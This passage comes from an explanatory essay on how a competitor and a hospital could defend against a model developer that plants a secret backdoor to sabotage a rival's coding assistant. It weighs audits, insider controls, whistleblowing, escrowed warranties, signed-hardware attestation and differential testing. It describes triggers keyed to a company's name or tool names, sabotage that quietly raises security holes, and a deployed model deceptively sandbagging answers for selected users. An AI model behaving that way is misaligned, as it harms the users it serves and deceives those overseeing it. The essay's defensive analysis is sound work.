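An audit is one of the few safeguards that could work against A's leaders, but only if they don't control what the auditor sees. They could hand over a clean dataset and hide the poisoned one. An auditor would therefore have to compare the data with independent records from the training, such as checkpoint hashes. The research agenda on secret loyalties discussed earlier similarly recommends that evaluation tools come from a different source than the systems they evaluate.

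### Internal controls and whistleblowers

A company can make sabotage harder by *separating duties*, so that no one person can choose the training data, approve it and release the finished model. The EU's Code also requires signatories to guard against insiders. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists the main measures: background checks, training staff to recognise insider threats, isolating models so that they can't copy themselves, and checking training data for tampering.

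The Code's definition of insider threats includes senior management, which is unusual and sensible. But the company itself applies the measures against these threats, and a chief executive who wants a backdoor can tell the security team to make an exception. The secret-loyalties agenda recommends strict access controls for executives as well as staff. These controls would help if they left a record that an outside auditor could read and executives couldn't delete.

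Separating duties also forces a dishonest executive to involve more people. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows about the backdoor has a 2% chance of revealing it each year. The chance that it comes out within five years is then about 10% if one person knows and about 40% if five people know.

Those chances depend on how safe employees feel about speaking up. The Code's examples of a healthy risk culture include reminding staff of the whistleblower policy every year and not retaliating against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks. But these are indicators rather than a binding ban on retaliation, and they might not cover an employee who reported the sabotage of a single competitor. American federal law does protect employees from liability for revealing trade secrets if they do so in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to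 report a suspected violation of the law.

Whistleblowing is probably the most practical check on A's leaders, because it needs no new technology and the leaders can't carry out the sabotage without some technical help. It works less well in a small company where the founder trains the model personally.

### Promises with money behind them

A developer could promise in a contract that its model contains no undisclosed behaviour that depends on who is using it. Free licences normally offer no such warranty, so a competitor building on the model would probably have to pay for one. The warranty would let the competitor sue over a breach without proving that the developer intended harm, and the contract could also give the competitor the right to inspect the developer's training records.

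B can't learn much from the signature alone, because a dishonest developer could sign the same warranty. B would have more reason to trust it if A also deposited money with a third party, which would pay B if an arbitrator found a backdoor. With a deposit of $10 million and a 2% chance of exposure, A would expect to lose $200,000, which cancels its gain in the earlier example. An honest developer with a one in 10,000 chance of losing the deposit by mistake would expect to lose only $1,000. The deposit works whatever A's leaders intend, as long as they can't get the money back early and the company isn't about to collapse.

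### Whether the served model is the one described

If B buys access to A's model instead of downloading it, B also needs to know that A isn't changing the answers on its own servers. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* uses the Fable episode to show that good training isn't enough. Under Anthropic's published constitution, Claude should be open about any help it withholds, rather than "deceptively sandbagging its response", but the hidden limits Anthropic applied after training worked against this.

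Forethought proposes that companies pledge not to secretly make answers worse for selected users, and that they publish standards for the whole system, including the software around the model. Employees could then report breaches. Forethought calls the protection from such promises "rather weak" and expects outside verification to replace them eventually. A company whose leaders were already deceiving a competitor that builds on its model could break the pledge too.

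Secure computer chips could provide stronger evidence. Some can issue a signed statement of which program and weights they have loaded, and A's leaders could not easily forge the chip's signature. The statement would also have to cover the software that prepares each request, because A could spoil the answers by adding a hidden instruction without changing the weights. Even then, the statement would confirm only which model A was running, and that model could already have a backdoor.

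### What B and C can do for themselves

B's easiest precaution is to give the model less information about B. It could leave its name out of the system prompt, give its tools generic names, and have its own software add the product name to answers where customers expect it. This would avoid triggering a backdoor that depended on B's name or the name of one of its tools. A backdoor with a more flexible trigger might still activate in response to the way B words its instructions.

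B should also test the model in its actual product, after fine-tuning and again whenever the product changes. Suppose B handles 100,000 coding requests a day. It could run 1% of them a second time with every sign of B's identity removed, and use automated security tools to compare the two sets of answers. Customers would see only the original answers. One day's 1,000 repeated requests would give B a good chance of detecting the rise in security holes from 8% to 12%, and would use about 1% more computing power. B would need permission to reuse customers' requests.

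To help it recover once it found a problem, B could keep a model from another developer ready and send it a small share of requests to check that it works. B would have to check that model's ancestry, since models with different names may both descend from A's. Being able to switch quickly also makes B a less attractive target. If B switched after losing 2,000 sales instead of 10,000, A's gain in the example would fall from $200,000 to $40,000. With $10 million to lose if exposed, A would then find the sabotage unprofitable once the chance of exposure passed 0.4%, instead of 2%.

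B could also start from a model whose developer doesn't sell a competing assistant. That removes the commercial motive, but a government, a rogue employee or an outsider could still plant a backdoor. B may have to give up the best available model, because the companies that make the strongest coding models often sell coding assistants too.

The hospital has less time and money for testing, and it isn't the intended target. It could still ask a model from a different developer to review each script, then run the script on copies of a few patients' records. A script that puts results in the wrong record would probably fail that check, whether the cause was a backdoor or an ordinary mistake.
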